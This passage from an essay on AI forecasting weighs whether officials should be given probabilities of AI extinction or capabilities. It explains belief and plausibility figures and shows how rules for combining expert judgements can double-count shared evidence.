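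### Should officials be given probabilities at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using some probabilities in policy, however well a report words them. In a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to support a forecast of human extinction caused by AI. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to calculate the probability from theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third is subjective judgement, which they regard as putting a number on a feeling.

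A good record on ordinary questions would not show that a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unrelated dangers a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. Even if none of the dangers occurred, it would take about 300 outcomes for the 1% estimate to become hard to defend, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government needs to justify restrictions to the people they affect, and cannot do so with a number whose basis those people cannot examine.

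*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group concerned about AI put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. These estimates differ by a factor of 250, so an official could justify almost any policy by choosing which one to use.

The standard reply is that a decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. A government that declines to spend 1 to avert a loss of 100 acts as though the chance of that loss were below 1%, and nobody can challenge that number unless it is written down. This is a strong argument for making assumptions explicit, but it doesn't show that officials need a single number. A decision rule that uses a range, like the one in the hurricane example, also makes its assumptions explicit.

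Sarma and colleagues respond to doubts about forecasting by arguing that making even an imprecise forecast of AGI forces people to state their assumptions about computing power, algorithms and the automation of research. They are right, and this is a reason to publish the assumptions, but stating them does not make the resulting date any more reliable.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to forecasts of nearer capabilities, because their outcomes are known within months or years. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten capabilities a 30% chance and another gives each a 60% chance. If only three arrive, the result counts against the second forecaster, because the chance of three or fewer at 60% is about 5% if the outcomes are independent. In practice the test is weaker, because one year of fast AI progress can bring most of the ten at once.

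The existing forecasting records are not reassuring. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts of AI test scores, collected by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. The actual score on a mathematics test fell in the extreme upper tail of their forecast distributions. In the second year, the AI researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

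In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave about 81% or more, and another quarter gave about 30% or less. Experts can therefore differ widely even on a question with a clear outcome. These forecasts can be scored before 2040 only if AI solves one of the problems.

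Steinhardt's results suggest that forecasters erred in the same direction, at least on tests whose answers can be checked. The results are a reason to adjust similar forecasts and widen their ranges, and they exist only because the forecasters gave numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is stronger for forecasts with longer horizons and vaguer targets. Forecasters can use a record like Steinhardt's to predict a test score in 2027, but they have almost no such record for predicting AGI in 2045.

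### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, proposes reporting more than a single probability. In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one side has a star, and at most 4/6, because two sides don't. Someone asked for one probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that answer doesn't show how much is unknown.

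Belief is the strength of the evidence for a statement. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it:

belief = evidence for

plausibility = 1 − evidence against

Suppose an adviser considers whether an AI system will run a chemistry laboratory without human staff by 2036. The adviser assigns 0.3 to evidence that it will, 0.2 to evidence that it won't, and leaves 0.5 uncommitted because nobody has the relevant information. The belief that it will is then 0.3, the plausibility is 0.8, and the gap of 0.5 is the adviser's ignorance.

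Lohn converts these figures to a probability by dividing the evidence for by all the committed evidence, which gives 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Very different states of knowledge can produce the same 60%:

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Uncommitted | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.003 | 0.998 | 60% |

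The last row describes an adviser who knows almost nothing, but a reader could not tell this from the 60% alone. Another possible conversion splits the uncommitted part evenly between yes and no, which would give 55% in the second row and about 50% in the third.

The method can also show where two groups disagree. The sceptics and the concerned group could both assign 0.0005 to evidence for extinction and still arrive at probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, if the sceptics assigned 0.4995 to evidence against it and the concerned group only 0.0015. They would then disagree only about the evidence against extinction. Lohn therefore wants officials to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

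Those two questions are useful even to someone who never calculates a belief. Plausibility figures can mislead, because plausibility rises as knowledge falls. With no evidence, it is 1 both for a capability arriving by 2030 and for it not arriving. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may prompt more aggressive policy, but an official who mistook a plausibility of 0.8 for an 80% chance would be treating ignorance as evidence. Forecasts should always state belief and plausibility together. Lohn acknowledges that both are as subjective as the probabilities they accompany.

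### When two sources are one

Belief and plausibility do not solve the problem of related forecasts. Suppose two advisers each assign 0.6 to evidence that a capability will arrive by 2030, nothing to evidence against it, and 0.4 to ignorance. The usual way to combine them, Dempster's rule, multiplies the parts:

| | Second adviser: evidence for (0.6) | Second adviser: uncommitted (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
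| **First adviser: evidence for (0.6)** | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| **First adviser: uncommitted (0.4)** | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Only the last cell leaves the question open, so the combined belief is

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

This is right if the two advisers have separate evidence. If both rely only on the same METR results, there is only one source, and the belief should stay at 0.6. The rule gives the same answer in both cases, so ten advisers who rely only on those results would produce a combined belief of 0.9999.

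Lohn states that Dempster's rule and a variant, Yager's rule, are for independent assessments, and suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence. With two experts, this method multiplies their figures for each category, takes the square root, and then rescales the results to add up to one. If two advisers give identical figures, including 0.6 for one category, the pooled figure for that category is still 0.6.

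The choice of rule can also matter when the evidence points the other way. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and treat all the rest as evidence against it. Dempster's rule assumes that their evidence is independent, so it counts two separate cases for safety and gives a combined belief of 4%, lower than either expert's. If the experts had read the same articles, that assumption would be wrong, and logarithmic pooling, which doesn't make it, would give 17%.

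Logarithmic pooling can turn two weak beliefs into certainty. Suppose two experts each assign 0.15 to evidence for a catastrophe. One leaves the remaining 0.85 uncommitted, and the other assigns it to evidence against. Pooling multiplies the experts' values in each category. The products for "uncommitted" and "evidence against" are zero because one expert entered zero in each, so rescaling raises evidence for a catastrophe to 1. Lohn warns that combination rules can produce paradoxes, and this one is a good reason never to enter an exact zero.

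Most AI forecasts fall between complete independence and complete duplication, so a rough solution is to average the answers for those two cases. The combined belief is 0.84 if the second adviser has separate evidence and 0.6 if it has a copy, so a reader who thinks these equally likely would use 0.72. The reader still has to judge how much the sources share, as with ordinary probabilities.

### Do officials use the forecasts?

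Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because forecasts seldom show how a decision would change the outcome. The explanation is reasonable, but they cite no study for it. They also observe that policy did not change dramatically after any single AI milestone. Officials may have ignored the forecasts, or read them and judged the milestones unimportant.

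The Forecasting Research Institute's work appears in documents that officials receive. Bengio and colleagues say they added its forecasts and the OECD's scenarios to their report to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. But a forecast in a report for ministers may never affect a budget or a law. Showing that it did would require finding a decision that changed because of it, and officials' own accounts may overstate or understate its influence.

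Sarma and colleagues report that participants in RAND policy exercises held in 2024 made very different recommendations depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Two officials who agree on a forecast's date may therefore favor opposite policies if the forecast does not clearly define what it is predicting. The exercises were simulations, so they cannot show how much weight officials give to forecasts when money and elections are at stake.

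The experiments on the IPCC's wording mostly tested ordinary readers, and Lohn reports no test of belief and plausibility with officials. Researchers could test officials directly and cheaply by giving groups of them the same AI forecast as a single probability, as a probability with a level of confidence, or as a belief and a plausibility, and asking each group which precautions it would fund. They could also tell half of each group that all the forecasts rely on METR's data, to see whether those officials give less weight to the forecasts' agreement.
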